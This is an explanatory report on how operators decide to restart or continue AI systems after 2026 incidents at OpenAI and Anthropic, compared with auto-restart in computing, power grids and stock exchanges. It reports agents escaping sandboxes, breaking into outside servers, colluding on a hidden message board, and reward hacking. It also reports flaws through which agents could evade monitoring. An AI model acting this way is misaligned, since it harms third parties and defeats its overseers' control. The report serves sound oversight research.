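# Human judgement and automated checks in decisions to restart or continue an AI system after an incident

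## What is decided when a halted AI system is restarted?

When an AI system breaks down or does something harmful, its operator may halt it, which means stopping its training, its testing, or its use inside or outside the company that built it. The restart decision is the choice to let the halted system run again, in full or in part. A person can make this decision, and so can a program that compares the system's state with fixed criteria, which are conditions that someone wrote down beforehand and that the system either meets or fails.

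OpenAI had to decide whether to restart its most advanced models at least twice in 2026. In July its agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line) broke into another company's systems. In September a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training until 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Most restart decisions are much smaller, such as when a coding assistant stops halfway through a job and the user decides whether to click "continue".

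### Crashes, misbehaviour, rollbacks and warnings

The simplest halt is a crash. A large training run can occupy thousands of processors for weeks, and if one fails, the whole run can stop. Engineers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and whatever else the run needs to continue. After a crash, software can replace the faulty machine and resume the run from the last checkpoint. The decision to restart is easy because a hardware test can show whether the fault is gone, and a failed processor is no reason to distrust the model.

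When an AI system has behaved harmfully, the model itself may be at fault, and a restart puts the same weights back into use, often in the same surroundings. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published voluntary practices for such cases, which the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or the information on it. The definition excludes actions that an attacker steered the agent into, for instance by planting instructions in text it read, because the agencies treat those actions as instructed.

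The repair needed for a restart depends on whether the agent followed planted instructions or left its task unprompted. If it followed planted instructions, the operator can remove the text and screen what the agent reads. If it left its task unprompted, the operator needs some reason to believe that it will not do so again. A clean disk and a working network connection do not provide that reason.

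An operator can attempt a repair by rolling the model back to an earlier checkpoint, which removes everything it has learned since. This removes the harmful tendency only if it arose after the checkpoint, and the operator may not know when it arose. The operator must still decide whether to restart the rolled-back model. Rollback also does not retrieve a sent email or restore a deleted record. Halting has the same limit. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a documentation page for software developers, warns that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions. The three agencies add a difficulty specific to training, which is that recovery should neither reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident nor make later bad behaviour harder to detect. A developer who only penalises what the alarm caught could end up with a model that does the same thing undetected.

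Sometimes a monitor (software, often itself an AI model, that watches a system's actions or reasoning and raises alarms or stops it) reports a concern while the system keeps working. Staff then face a continuation decision, which is whether to let it keep running. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's procedure for its own research. When monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule is cautious because doubt leads to a pause, but the activity continues while the teams investigate. OpenAI's target for issuing an alert is also 30 minutes after the monitoring raises the concern, so about an hour could pass between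 the first sign and the pause.

### One task, one workload, one training run

The smallest decision of this kind is whether a single task should continue after an automated check has stopped one of its actions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the rule for GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity capability. Automated classifiers check Astra's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex, OpenAI may then ask the user to review the action before the task continues. In the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model, the task stops.

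OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* advises users to read the monitor's findings and compare them with what the agent did and what they wanted it to do. Users who cannot tell whether continuing is appropriate should leave the task stopped. Those who believe the agent acted safely and as instructed can let it continue, if the product offers that option. The monitor stays active and can pause the task again. In some cases, such as on mobile devices, OpenAI cannot give a detailed explanation, and the user cannot resume the chat.

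API customers, by contrast, have no general way to resume a conversation that the monitor has stopped, and OpenAI tells them not to retry the blocked work automatically. They can examine what the agent did and start over. For certain kinds of API request, the monitor can send an alert without stopping the conversation. Customers who set up these alerts and read them can then decide whether to let the work continue.

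At the next level up, the decision is whether to restart a workload, such as a training environment, an evaluation or a batch of experiments. After the July break-in, OpenAI paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one by one to determine which could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed further changes. In mid-August a significant number were still waiting to move to stricter environments, with safety and alignment research given priority. The decision at this level depends largely on where the model runs, because the same model may be safe under strong isolation and unsafe with an open network connection.

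The largest decision is whether to restart a whole training run or a public deployment. On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning (RL) run, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Before restarting, it put new safety and security requirements in place and used smaller-scale training to gather evidence about the model's behaviour. Unlike the smaller decisions, restarting a training run changes the model, so the evidence available at the restart describes a model that the run will replace. The decision is therefore partly a forecast, and it needs plans for checking the model again later.

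The scales also differ in what the people deciding know and how much time they have. A user reviewing one task knows what she asked for and may spend a minute deciding. A company restarting a training run can spend weeks on tests, but no single person there understands the whole system. An arrangement that works well for one may not work for the other.

### The two ways to be wrong

A restart decision can lead to an unsafe restart, where the system's fault is still present, or a needless delay, where the system was already safe to restart. OpenAI concedes that its checks for Astra can pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Its developer documentation also concedes that the monitor can miss problems. These are strictly errors in halting, but a false alarm becomes a needless delay when nobody lifts the halt, and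 under the API rule nobody can lift it.

A made-up example shows why it is hard to reduce both errors at once. Suppose an operator has 100 halted tasks, 20 of which still contain a fault. A test gives each task a suspicion score from 0 to 10. Faulty tasks tend to score higher than sound ones, but the two groups' scores overlap. The operator restarts every task that scores below a cut-off.

| Cut-off | Faulty tasks restarted (unsafe restarts) | Safe tasks held back (needless delays) |
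|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 of 20 | 40 of 80 |
| 6 | 6 of 20 | 8 of 80 |

Raising the cut-off can only add restarts, so the number of unsafe restarts cannot fall and the number of needless delays cannot rise. Lowering it does the reverse. As long as the scores stay the same, the operator can change the mix of errors but cannot reduce both kinds. Better evidence, such as from replaying every task in a sealed copy of its environment, might separate faulty systems from safe ones well enough to reduce both.

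Two decision-makers can use the same evidence unequally well, and much of the dispute over human judgement and fixed criteria depends on this difference. A person who sees a pattern in the logs that the score doesn't capture may make fewer errors of both kinds, restarting an unsafe system and keeping a safe one halted. If she is merely nervous or eager to get the system back, she only shifts the cut-off, which reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

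A needless delay is also harder to recognise than an unsafe restart. An unsafe restart may lead to a second incident that reveals the mistake. A delay seldom proves needless, because nobody finds out how the system would have behaved had it been running, though the people waiting for it are affected every day. OpenAI reports great cost and delays to its research from the tighter security. A general halt can also hinder safety work, because it stops the experiments that researchers use to understand the fault.

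### Four ways to arrange the decision

A hypothetical agent matches supplier invoices for a wholesaler overnight. At two in the morning, its usual export tool stops responding. The agent looks for another way to deliver its file, and a monitor halts it when it starts copying a table of suppliers' bank details into a shared folder outside the accounts system.

The first design, automatic restart, resumes the agent as soon as fixed criteria are met. The wholesaler has four: the export tool responds, the agent's permissions match an approved list, no copied file remains in the folder, and a trial on ten invoices writes nothing outside the accounts system. All four are met by 2:06, and the agent resumes work. If the tool fails again at 3:00, the agent may well use the folder again, because none of the criteria covers what it does when the tool is down.

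OpenAI does something similar on a very small scale. Its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that the company holds some responses for an automated check and releases those it can provide safely, with no action by the user. An automatic check need not be deterministic, though. A deterministic check, such as a comparison of two permission lists, applies a rule set in advance and always gives the same verdict on the same input. An AI monitor's opinion can also serve as a criterion, but it may vary when the monitor reads the same input again.

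The wholesaler could add a lockout, which disables automatic restart until a person resets the system. With a limit of three halts a night, the agent restarts after the first and second, but after the third it stays down until an engineer arrives at eight. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a similar limit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones, after which the agent usually looks for a safer route. If the agent still cannot make progress after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product falls back to manual approval. A lockout guards against faults that halt the agent repeatedly in one night, but does little about a fault that recurs every other week. The wholesaler's agent also gets two more chances to expose the bank details before the limit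 takes effect.

In the third design, the agent must meet the criteria before a person decides. This is a human decision point, meaning that the agent stays halted until a named person or group approves the restart. At eight, the finance systems manager receives the four results, all passes. She cannot approve a restart if any result is a fail, but she can refuse one when all are passes. She refuses because she remembers that an outside auditor can open the shared folder, and nobody had written a criterion about who could read it. The three agencies recommend a fuller version of this sequence. The operator rebuilds from verified copies, confirms that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, and checks that the strengthened controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying it. It records the decision and the remaining risk, and resumes only when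 its leadership is satisfied. Compared with automatic restart on the same criteria, giving a person only the power to refuse adds no unsafe restarts, but it can add delay, and the wholesaler has already lost a night's work.

The fourth design gives the manager the monitor's findings and the agent's recent actions, but no fixed criteria. OpenAI's arrangement for paused ChatGPT tasks comes close to this, since OpenAI tells users what to compare but leaves the standard to them. The manager can still hold the agent back over the auditor. She can also restart it when it would have failed a formal test for a trivial reason, such as one of the ten trial invoices being out of date. This freedom lets her correct errors in both directions, but also make them. A colleague on the next shift might decide the same case differently without either of them breaking a rule.

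An operator can apply any of the four as a staged restart, in which each step allows limited access and has its own conditions for moving to the next. The wholesaler might first let the agent read invoices, and only later let it export anything.

### The case for each side

Fixed criteria can be applied quickly. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. That is mainly an argument for automatic halts, since a halted agent can usually wait for a person, but waiting wastes a lot of time when halts are frequent and most of them are false alarms. Fixed criteria also treat identical cases the same way at any hour, provided that the checks are deterministic. Perhaps their greatest advantage is that people write them before the incident, when nobody yet knows which product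 launch will be delayed or whose project will stand idle. A manager under pressure can persuade herself that a risk is acceptable, but to get past a failed criterion she has to override or rewrite it, and either action leaves a record.

People can catch faults that the criteria miss, because the criteria cover only those their writers thought of. A technically secure system can still cause harm through wrong outputs, unsafe decisions or unintended actions, as MeriTalk's account of the NIST work also notes. At the wholesaler, the permissions matched the approved list and the trial run was clean, but an outsider could still open the folder the agent had turned to. The manager caught this because she knew who used the folder. Similarly, a ChatGPT user looking at a paused task knows what she meant by her request, while the monitor has to infer it. However, the manager might not have remembered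 the auditor if this had been her fortieth approval of the morning.

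## How did OpenAI and Anthropic decide to resume after the 2026 incidents?

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted parts of their work in 2026 and later resumed it, and both have published some account of how they did so. Each company decided for itself when to resume, mostly based on requirements it had written after the incidents began. The people who wrote those requirements therefore already knew which training runs were paused.

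The largest case began in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Agents escaped their sandbox (a sealed computing environment) and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test tasks. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to the break-in the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

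### The restart on 7 July

OpenAI had already restarted the same kind of evaluation once, days before the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, an internal team saw an agent in late May leaving messages for other agents on an internal package server, which was meant only for installing software. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to agents in a cyber evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the server failed under the volume of agent activity. The next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over the server, and took it offline.

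Engineers then rebuilt the server, removed the shared credentials that the agents had misused, and blocked the routes they had taken. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Within about a day, agents were on the internet again, and they soon had a new message board.

This is the clearest unsafe restart that either company has described. The engineers repaired the faults they had found in the server, but the agents still tended to look for ways around any obstacle when a task was too hard. OpenAI describes the same persistence in a model built for long tasks, which often kept trying to get out of its sandbox where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. A simple check could easily have missed the problem. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July, so a test of whether the server refused such requests might well have passed.

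Human judgement also failed here, though not always for the same reason. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the improvised message board or did not grasp what it meant, and approved repairs to a server without knowing that its users were cooperating against it. The on-call staff on 27 June knew much more, since responders had already identified the message board, but they still let the run continue. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, faults OpenAI for letting work go on after early warnings and for not passing the information up.

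### What OpenAI halted after the break-in

On 20 July OpenAI blocked the evaluation from running and cut its research containers off from outside networks. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal research model that carried out most of the break-in, and of models derived from it. It was also moving the weights into restricted storage. Four days later staff found another checkpoint from the same family and shut it down too.

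OpenAI has not announced a restart of that model. The company's later restart decisions mostly concerned other models, which would run in a rebuilt version of the environment that model had escaped from. Those decisions were easier in one respect, because OpenAI did not have to show that it had fixed the model most responsible. But a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the break-in, and on 19 July a model from the same family as Astra had regained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says Astra itself had no part in the Hugging Face incident.

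No workload under review could resume automatically, not even lower-risk cyber evaluations. Each had to meet conditions on its environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review, and OpenAI has published an outline of the main ones. Code written by a model must run under stronger isolation, and breaking into any single service must not be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory for all RL training and evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the workloads it covers. On 7 August, OpenAI extended the monitoring requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

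Engineers can check most of these conditions by inspection. For example, they can see whether a workload runs in the required kind of sandbox and whether the monitor is connected. Before restarting its largest RL run, OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. That condition is less definite, and OpenAI has not said how much evidence would be enough.

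### The two-week pause and the restart on 28 August

Alongside the workload reviews, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to advances in Astra's cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could no longer rule out that those capabilities had reached its "critical" level. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, committed it to pausing development at that level, and that the pause was the first time OpenAI had halted any AI development over safety concerns.

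OpenAI has been inconsistent about how much the Hugging Face incident and Astra's capability each counted in the decision to pause. It told reporters on 18 August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On 1 September it described the same two weeks as a pause after the Hugging Face incident to harden its training infrastructure. If the incident caused the pause, the obvious condition for restarting is that the same thing cannot happen again. But if the cause was Astra's capability, the safeguards have to be strong enough for a more dangerous model, which is a harder test and can't be worked out from the incident alone. OpenAI may well have applied both conditions, but it has published neither as a standard that a run could pass or fail.

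The largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still listed it as on hold on 26 August. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August and announced this on 1 September, saying its new requirements were in place. OpenAI kept some smaller experimental runs on hold, so it did not order the restarts by size alone.

The same announcement contains the most specific behavioural evidence from this period. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the July evaluation and added decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This test comes close to replaying the original incident and is better evidence than a list of repairs to the network. However, OpenAI presented the result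 as part of its case for releasing Astra, and did not say that the result determined its decision to restart. The restarted run was also for future versions of Astra, whose behaviour could change with more training.

### The 30-minute rule

Under OpenAI's new rule, staff should pause an activity unless they can prove a top-priority alarm false within 30 minutes. The rule addresses the kind of decision that went wrong on 27 June, when responders confirmed that the alarm reflected real activity by agents but on-call staff still saw no need to stop. If that alarm had counted as top priority, the new rule would have made the confirmation a reason to pause. Staff no longer need to show that the activity is dangerous enough to justify the interruption.

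OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, which would have been ample time to stop the evaluation. However, this estimate is retrospective, and OpenAI says it used hindsight from the investigation to improve the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour. The monitor may therefore perform better on this incident than on new ones. The June alarm came two weeks before the breach and did not prevent it, so an early warning would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

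Under the rule, people decide whether to pause. Paged staff can end an experiment, and OpenAI is working on a fallback that would terminate an evaluation if nobody answers within a short time. Its stated end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. It has announced nothing similar for restarts, so on present plans people will still decide whether to resume.

It is less clear what those people must show before they lift a pause. Suppose a team pauses a run after 30 minutes of doubt, and an hour later finds an innocent explanation that seems likely but can't be proved. The published rule would require a pause on that evidence, but it does not say whether a run that is already paused must stay paused. OpenAI's technical report says that the company's revised incident procedure will clarify decision rights, including "approving restoration". OpenAI published that promise on 26 August,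 two days before it restarted its largest run, and has not said whether it had settled the matter by the restart.

### The second pause, September to October

In September, the research model got out of an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a syndicated wire story, dates this to 2 September, but OpenAI's statement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), gives 20 September. OpenAI's date is the better one, and NDTV's may be a typo that dropped the zero.

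By then, 23 days had passed since the 28 August restart. The escape suggests that OpenAI had declared its new requirements met while its containment still had a gap. It does not prove that the restart was unsafe, because OpenAI has not said whether the research model had anything to do with the restarted run. The escape was caused by a configuration error, which a deterministic check can catch if someone has written one for it.

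OpenAI paused frontier training (the training of its most advanced models) and, unlike in the summer, assembled teams of agents to look for weaknesses in its research environments. The agents ran on the models it considered most capable of cyberattack. They found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of the virtual machines meant to contain them, and a hidden way to pass information between machines. But according to OpenAI's statement, they found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from the company's monitors.

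That finding is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI had cut most of the connections through which a model might reach the internet, but kept some for measurement, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that its "red-teaming agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services". Those flaws gave the agents limited forms of internet access. OpenAI's reassurance therefore rests on the difficulty of using such flaws unnoticed, which depends on monitoring as well as on restricting access.

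OpenAI says it fixed what the agents found and tightened its network restrictions. It resumed frontier RL training and internal use of the models on 1 October, eleven days after the incident. It has not said whether the agents attacked the repaired environment again before that date and failed. A failed second attack would be an obvious condition for restarting, and easy to report. The company has since reserved computing power for continuous attacks of this kind and made them part of the safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) that it uses to decide whether frontier training can proceed.

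The model that escaped in September was already working without internet access, in what OpenAI calls an "offline world", a stored copy of web pages on which models can practise browsing. The October restart kept the ban on internet access, which some headlines presented as new, and strengthened the barriers around it. OpenAI plans to lift the ban at a later stage, when better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company has not said what those improvements would look like, so nobody outside it knows the condition for that stage.

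The public learned on 23 October that OpenAI had resumed frontier training on 1 October. By then, The Straits Times reports, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A review that began after July had uncovered this past activity. The newspaper describes the review as still in progress, so OpenAI resumed training before it had a full account of what its agents had done.

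### What METR and Redwood Research examined

METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, had closer access to OpenAI than any other outsiders whose work is public. Neither of their two separate pieces of work was an inspection of a restart.

The first was an investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which METR (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents communicating on the message board. OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts on 15 and 16 August, after METR reported that the earlier data was incomplete. This gave outsiders a way to check OpenAI's account of what had gone wrong while the largest run was still on hold.

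The second piece of work tested OpenAI's internal monitoring. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each group examined internal code and documents and talked to technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found a flaw through which agents could have kept hundreds of their recent actions from being monitored, and a way for coding agents to get past their restrictions and act with all the permissions of the person running them. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* adds that two settings could have switched off monitoring for new agents. The researchers also estimated that only 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, so up to a quarter of it could not have set off an alarm however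 good the monitor was.

OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October. They had also assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked, so their percentages may be badly out of date for October. Still, the claim that agents could not easily escape unnoticed relies on the monitoring they had found ways around. It would have been natural to publish an independent test of the repaired system with the October restart.

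Outsiders also have to take the review partly on trust. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The two groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

### Anthropic's rollback and its April freeze

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's first two halts of the year, which began with problems in training, before any public incident. In February the company noticed odd behaviour while training a model called Mythos Preview with reinforcement learning (RL). The model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was adding many caveats to its answers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Both were signs of reward hacking, in which a model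 earns rewards without doing what the task intended.

Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint that it says predated the behaviour. It also changed the training environments, the sets of tasks and scoring rules from which the model had learned it. Changing the environments was at least as important as going back to the checkpoint, because the model would probably have learned the same behaviour again in the old ones. Losing three days of training is a small loss if staff can tell roughly when the behaviour started. Anthropic does not report what test, if any, showed that the older checkpoint was free of it.

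By spring Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could review them. It also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because doing so could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, but it does not say how much training continued during the freeze. Its teams rebuilt the underlying software and the review process while the staff responsible for each environment tested and repaired it.

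During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in production for faults that included reward hacking and broken tasks. It reinstated them only once they were fixed. Of the restarts either company describes, this one comes closest to using fixed criteria, because there was an agreed specification and no repaired environment could enter another training run without a new certification. People still helped apply the criteria, and Anthropic concedes that some reviewers wrongly dismissed valid flags, which left flawed environments in use.

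In a later experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it misbehaved more than the company's public models. Wrongly certifying an environment can therefore make a model behave dangerously, as well as waste training time. However, the experiment used a much higher concentration of bad environments than a normal run would, so it doesn't show how much harm a few missed ones cause.

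In April, Anthropic also halted some of the work done by its staff. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers out of model training and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old job, and by early summer most had. Anthropic has not published the criteria, but it says the wider security effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The July disclosures concerned that area, so teams could meet every criterion and return to their old jobs while the gap remained.

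### Anthropic's summer pause

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported a fourth case from its own tests. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

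Before restarting its internal evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier to detect unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks any action it flags, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved high-risk tests into stronger sandboxes and ran automated monitors over the transcripts of recent evaluations. The monitors found no escapes from Anthropic's own sandboxes to outside systems, but they did find configuration errors that models had used. Anthropic was still fixing those errors on 31 August, when it reported that internal evaluations were running again.

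Anthropic wrote a set of practices for outside evaluators. They should verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each task is solvable, since agents given an impossible task tend to look for other ways to finish it. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices, and has resumed outside evaluations. It does not say how it checks that these organisations keep the commitment.

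Anthropic resumed most of the RL environments with a similar classifier, modified so that training would not reward the model for evading it. Some high-risk environments stayed halted until someone could review them manually, and others were on hold for an updated classifier. Anthropic has not explained how it decided which environments could resume, which needed human review and which needed the updated classifier, though that choice may have mattered as much as the reviews.

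Anthropic resumed much of this work before it knew why its models had behaved as they did. On 31 August, it was still assessing the incidents and planning an independent review by METR. The restarts relied mainly on containment and monitoring, which can be a reasonable basis as long as both work. In October, Anthropic went further and began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*.

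### Approvers, pass marks and dissent

The table sets the restarts side by side. Its last column covers only checks by outsiders that are public.

| Halt | What had to change | Who or what judged | What restarted | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber evaluations, early July | Rebuilt server, no shared credentials | Unknown | Cyber evaluations, 7 July | None before the restart |
| OpenAI, research workloads and RL, July to August | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring, more evidence of alignment | OpenAI, workload by workload | Limited code execution first; largest run on 28 August | METR and Redwood on the incident and on July's monitoring |
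| OpenAI, frontier training, September | Repairs after attacks by its own agents | OpenAI | RL and internal use on 1 October, without live internet | None of the restart |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview run, February | Earlier checkpoint, altered environments | Anthropic | The same run, minus three days | None |
| Anthropic, RL environments, April | Common specification, repairs | New certification process | Each environment after its repair | None |
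| Anthropic, evaluations and RL, summer | Classifiers, stronger sandboxes, commitments from partners | Anthropic, with manual review for some environments | Most RL and both kinds of cyber evaluation by 31 August | METR review planned |

The companies document what they changed much better than how they decided to resume. Neither names a person who approved a restart. OpenAI says its repairs and investigation went through its usual safety governance, which includes its Safety Advisory Group (internal safety leaders who make recommendations to management) and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI does not say whether either body recommended or approved the restarts of 28 August and 1 October, or whether either could have refused them.

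There are also no published pass marks for how rarely a model must attack a decoy, how long a sandbox must withstand attack or how much traffic a monitor must cover before training may resume. Some of this secrecy is defensible, because a detailed description of a security test could help an attacker or the model being tested, but a coverage threshold or the number of failed escape attempts would reveal much less. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a run met the standard set for it or whether the standard changed while the run was paused.

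Neither company mentions anyone who argued against a restart or for an earlier one. Some disagreement seems likely when a company pauses its largest training run for weeks. The advice of 27 June is the closest these accounts come to recording an individual's judgement, and it was about whether to stop a run rather than restart one.

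## When does automatic restart work?

OpenAI let none of the workloads it reviewed after the July break-in restart by themselves. Automatic restart is routine for computing clusters, power lines and stock exchanges, where a human decision would only add delay after most halts. Their operators have used it long enough to learn where it goes wrong.

### Training jobs

Huawei Cloud's documentation page *Unconditional Auto Restart* describes two modes of automatic restart for training jobs that crash. In the ordinary automatic mode, the service restarts a job only if the problem was in its computing environment, and marks the job as failed after any other error. In the unconditional mode, it restarts the job whatever the cause, but no more than three times in a row.

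The unconditional mode can work without a diagnosis because a wrong guess wastes little computing time. Suppose a bug crashes a job forty minutes after its last checkpoint. Each restart loads that checkpoint and crashes at the same point, so three restarts waste two hours of computing before the job stops and a person has to investigate. If a network fault had caused the crash, the first restart would probably have worked without anyone stepping in. A job that saves no checkpoints can lose much more time, because every restart begins training from scratch. Huawei Cloud therefore tells customers to make sure their code can resume training before they switch the feature on.

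The service reacts only when a job fails, though. Anthropic's Mythos Preview run in February kept going while the model learned to game its rewards, so a rule like this would not have triggered. If the run had also crashed for an unrelated reason, an automatic restart would have restored the bad behaviour with the rest of the checkpoint.

### Power lines

A recloser is a switch on a power line that cuts the power after a fault and then tries to restore it. When lightning or a branch causes a short circuit, the current surges and the recloser opens. It waits a moment, so that the arc can die out or the branch can fall clear, and then closes. If the current is normal, the line stays on and customers notice a flicker. If the current surges again, the recloser repeats the cycle. After a set number of openings, it locks out and stays open until a crew has dealt with the line.

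Wischkaemper, Benner and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Diagnosing Protection Anomalies on Distribution Systems*, describe a common setting with four openings before lockout. The recloser opens quickly the first two times and more slowly the last two, which gives a fuse further down the line time to blow and isolate the damaged part. EPRI's *Reclose Blocking Automated*, a guide from the US electricity industry's research institute, describes the whole sequence as two or three attempts within about 30 seconds.

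Reclosers work because most faults on overhead lines go away. Electrical Engineering Portal, a trade website, puts the share of transient faults at 80–90%. Wischkaemper and colleagues cite studies in which up to 90% of faults cleared within three reclosing attempts, but they warn that these studies are decades old and may no longer hold. According to ABB's *Distribution Automation Handbook*, weather causes most of these faults, and they do not recur when the power returns.

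As a rough calculation, suppose 90 of every 100 faults are temporary. Reclosing then avoids 90 long outages but sends current into a damaged line the other 10 times. Reclosing does more good than harm if energising a damaged line does, on average, less than nine times as much harm as one avoidable outage.

On a dry, windy day, automatically restoring power to a damaged line may do far more harm. If a fallen tree is resting on the wires, every attempt may throw sparks. EPRI's *Reclose Blocking* explains that utilities in fire-prone areas may disable automatic restart, called reclosing, during the dry season. The line then stays off until a crew has assessed the situation, checked for fire and restored power by hand. Temporary faults may be as common as in winter, but reclosing when the fault is not temporary can start a fire that burns down a town. A fixed rule therefore decides whether reclosing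 is available. Some utilities base the rule on the season, and others are starting to use current wind and humidity.

This caution can also cause unnecessary outages. In high-risk periods, some utilities also set their equipment to trip without the usual delay. Wischkaemper and colleagues traced 79 brief surges over six and a half months to a single failing cable fitting. Every surge ended by itself, but three occurred while the fast settings were on, and the resulting trips cut off 1,900 customers while crews searched for a fault that had already cleared. CPUC's *Wildfire and Wildfire Safety* records the California utilities regulator's concern about how often such settings caused outages at the utility PG&E, and how far the outages spread. PG&E credits its programme with 72% fewer reportable ignitions in 2023 on the lines that used it. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't separate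 the effect of faster tripping from the effect of blocked reclosing.

Lockouts can also fail. Wischkaemper and colleagues, who have monitored power lines for decades, found twelve cases in which a recloser kept opening and closing for minutes, in the worst case about 1,100 times. They suspect that the mechanical lockout had broken in older hydraulic models. In most cases the utility did not know it had happened, and two of the reclosers malfunctioned the same way again within months. Each cycle sent more current into the fault and could have started a fire.

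On high-voltage transmission lines, engineers can set a recloser to make more checks before it closes. It can measure whether the sections on either side are live and, if both are, whether their voltages are synchronized. According to NERC (2009), the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, the equipment can cancel the attempt if conditions are not right within a set time, or wait indefinitely until they are.

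### Stock exchanges

US stock exchanges halt and resume trading in individual shares under rules that leave little to discretion. The Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For a large company's share averaging $25, the band is 5% either way, or $23.75 to $26.25. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause.

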